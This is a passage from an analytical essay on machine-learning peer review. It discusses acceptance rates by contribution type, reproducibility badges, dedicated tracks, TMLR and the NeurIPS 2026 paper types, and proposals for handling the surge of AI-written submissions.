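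The acceptance rate rose with the number of "yes" answers, except that papers with a "yes" to every question did worse than the trend, probably because some authors had ticked every box without checking. Releasing code raised reviewers' ratings of a paper's reproducibility by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but acceptance rates with and without code were nearly the same. Among authors who withheld code, only 29.8 percent reported every efficiency item, such as running time and the number of parameters, and 21.2 percent reported none.

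NAACL 2022 rewarded accepted papers with badges for releasing code, for releasing trained models and for results that others had reproduced. According to Magnusson and colleagues, 24.3 percent of papers received the code badge. That is far below the NeurIPS rate, but authors had to opt in, and others probably released code without asking for a badge. The badges could not affect which papers got in, because NAACL awarded them after acceptance. Many of the authors who received badges for releasing code would also have released it without one.

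### Efficiency papers with and without a track

A dedicated track, such as the one at EMNLP 2022, gives efficiency papers reviewers and chairs who value efficiency. A high acceptance rate in such a track would not prove that the track helped, because authors choose where to submit, and the best efficiency papers might have been accepted in any track.

The ACL 2023 chairs instead used contribution types to assign reviewers. Authors named their paper's type of contribution, reviewers named the types they were willing to judge, and software matched the two, so an efficiency paper on translation could go to a translation specialist interested in efficiency. About 85 percent of reviews had a match on contribution type. The table gives acceptance rates for the main program and Findings combined. A paper could have more than one type.

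| Type of contribution | Share of papers | Accepted | Accepted among papers without this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 61.5 percent | 46.7 percent | 47.3 percent |
| Released software or models | 12.1 percent | 56.8 percent | 45.6 percent |
| Efficiency | 9.6 percent | 50.3 percent | 46.6 percent |
| Theory | 3.8 percent | 56.9 percent | 46.5 percent |
| Reproduction study | 2.1 percent | 66.3 percent | 46.5 percent |
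| Survey | 1.6 percent | 44.4 percent | 47.0 percent |

Efficiency papers did slightly better than the rest, but with about 370 of them, a gap of 3.7 points could easily be chance. Rogers and colleagues found no significant effect of efficiency after accounting for other features of the papers. There is therefore no sign in these figures that reviewers held efficiency against papers, even without a track of their own. Reproduction studies did much better, but there were only about 80, and their authors may be unusually careful.

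ACL 2023 had separate tracks for two other types of work, which allows a rough comparison. The acceptance rate for interpretability papers was 52.7 percent inside their track and 51.6 percent outside it. For papers presenting new datasets and similar resources, it was 48.4 percent inside and 49.5 percent outside. A separate track seems to have made little difference to acceptance at ACL, which already matched reviewers by type of contribution. It might matter more where software assigns reviewers by topic alone.

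### Venues that ask a different question

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, goes further than adding a score or track. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They do not have to decide whether the paper is among the best quarter of submissions, and the journal accepts papers all year, so papers do not compete for places in a program. In the running example, the authors could claim a 0.7-point gain over the published baseline at almost six times the compute, and a reviewer would check that claim and judge whether it would interest some readers.

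TMLR papers can still reach a conference audience. The 2026 NeurIPS Journal Track featured 88 journal papers, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). These papers entered the program without competing for main-track places, but they are few compared with the thousands of papers the main track accepts. Authors choose whether to submit to TMLR, and those with a sound study that sets no record have the most reason to do so. A high share of careful papers there would therefore reflect authors' choices as well as the reviewing.

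In 2026, NeurIPS began asking main-track authors to label each paper with one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). All reviewers fill in the same form, but they interpret its criteria according to the paper's type, which is fixed after submission. For a Use-Inspired paper, for example, NeurIPS tells reviewers to expect datasets outside the standard benchmarks.

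The Concept & Feasibility type is for a highly original idea that one paper can't fully validate. One of the examples is a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new neural-network design tested mainly on small images of handwritten digits. This type should help groups with little compute, because a modest experiment can support a large idea, but the bar for originality and significance is high. Negative Results papers face the same bar and also have to explain the failure and contradict a popular belief.

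That is a difficult standard for work that corrects inflated benchmark gains. Melis and colleagues would probably have met it in 2017 by showing that a tuned older model beat its successors, because most researchers then believed the opposite. A paper showing that one method's 0.7-point lead disappears after tuning the baseline probably would not meet it. Such a paper would be better submitted to General, where the criteria for originality already credit the evaluation of existing methods.

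The high bar could also make decisions more arbitrary. That happened in the 2021 experiment as committees became more selective, and the two special types require reviewers to be selective about originality and significance. Because authors pick the label, acceptance rates by type would reflect their strategy as much as the reviewers' standards. NeurIPS could separate these effects by assigning some papers to two committees, as it did in 2021, and giving one committee the General guidelines and the other the special ones.

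A new category does not guarantee easier acceptance. NeurIPS opened a track for position papers in 2025 and accepted 40 of the 496 submissions that qualified for full review, or about 8 percent, a third of the main track's rate.

### Proposals for AI-written submissions

Language models have made papers much easier to produce. Raffel (2026) reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that a coding agent given a few example papers and a generic outline of the research process can write a plausible submission after a few hours on one GPU machine. NeurIPS received about 40,000 submissions in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. TMLR has limited how many papers each author may submit in a year.

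This complicates the case for crediting research that uses little compute. Requiring a record score was a poor filter, but it did stop papers whose authors had done almost no work. A reviewer who accepts small experiments and narrow claims now has to distinguish a careful study from one an AI agent produced overnight, and both may use eight GPU-hours.

Raffel offers three ideas, "roughly in decreasing order of ridiculousness." A print-only journal would require submissions, including diagrams, to be handwritten, so that every paper took some human effort. A fully automatic journal would send AI-written papers to AI reviewers, which would return a decision in minutes for a small fee. Acceptance would indicate that a paper met the basic requirements of research. A retrospective conference would take no submissions and instead invite researchers whose work had proved influential over the past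 year or so.

Of the three, the retrospective conference is best supported by the evidence on noise. If review scores are a poor guide to which accepted papers will matter, waiting a year should give better information. But the program committee would nominate the speakers, which favors people its members already know. Papers that use more hardware also get somewhat more citations, so a conference that rewarded influence would probably give compute-rich groups a slight advantage.

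Ehud Reiter, an editor of one of the ACL's journals, argues for lighter conference review in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?* Reiter notes that ARR's submissions more than doubled in a year, and thinks it is impossible to review so many papers well in three months. Reiter would use two reviewers instead of three, drop most author replies, and end the distinction between the main program and Findings. As evidence that reviewers miss important work, Reiter points to the ACL's awards for papers that proved influential 10 or 25 years later. None of those papers had won a best-paper award when it appeared.

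Fewer reviewers would make decisions noisier. In Huang's simulations of ICLR, there was disagreement on 23 to 30 percent of papers with two reviewers, compared with 20 to 25 percent with the actual number of reviewers. Reiter accepts lower precision in exchange for a higher acceptance rate, so that unusual work can be published. Under that plan, a sound paper with a small compute budget would have a better chance of acceptance, but a hiring committee would learn less from that acceptance.

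*Want Better ML Reviews?*, a position paper at ICML 2026, takes the opposite approach and tries to get more effort from reviewers. It argues that polite advice in reviewer guidelines will not bring real improvement, and proposes enforceable rules and a currency called OpenReview Points, which reviewers would earn for good reviews and spend on benefits such as free registration or extra review resources for their own papers. The experience with short papers at ACL 2023 supports the criticism of advice. The remedy is harder to judge, because someone would have to decide which reviews are good, and reviewers' opinions of one another's reviews may be as noisy as their opinions of papers.
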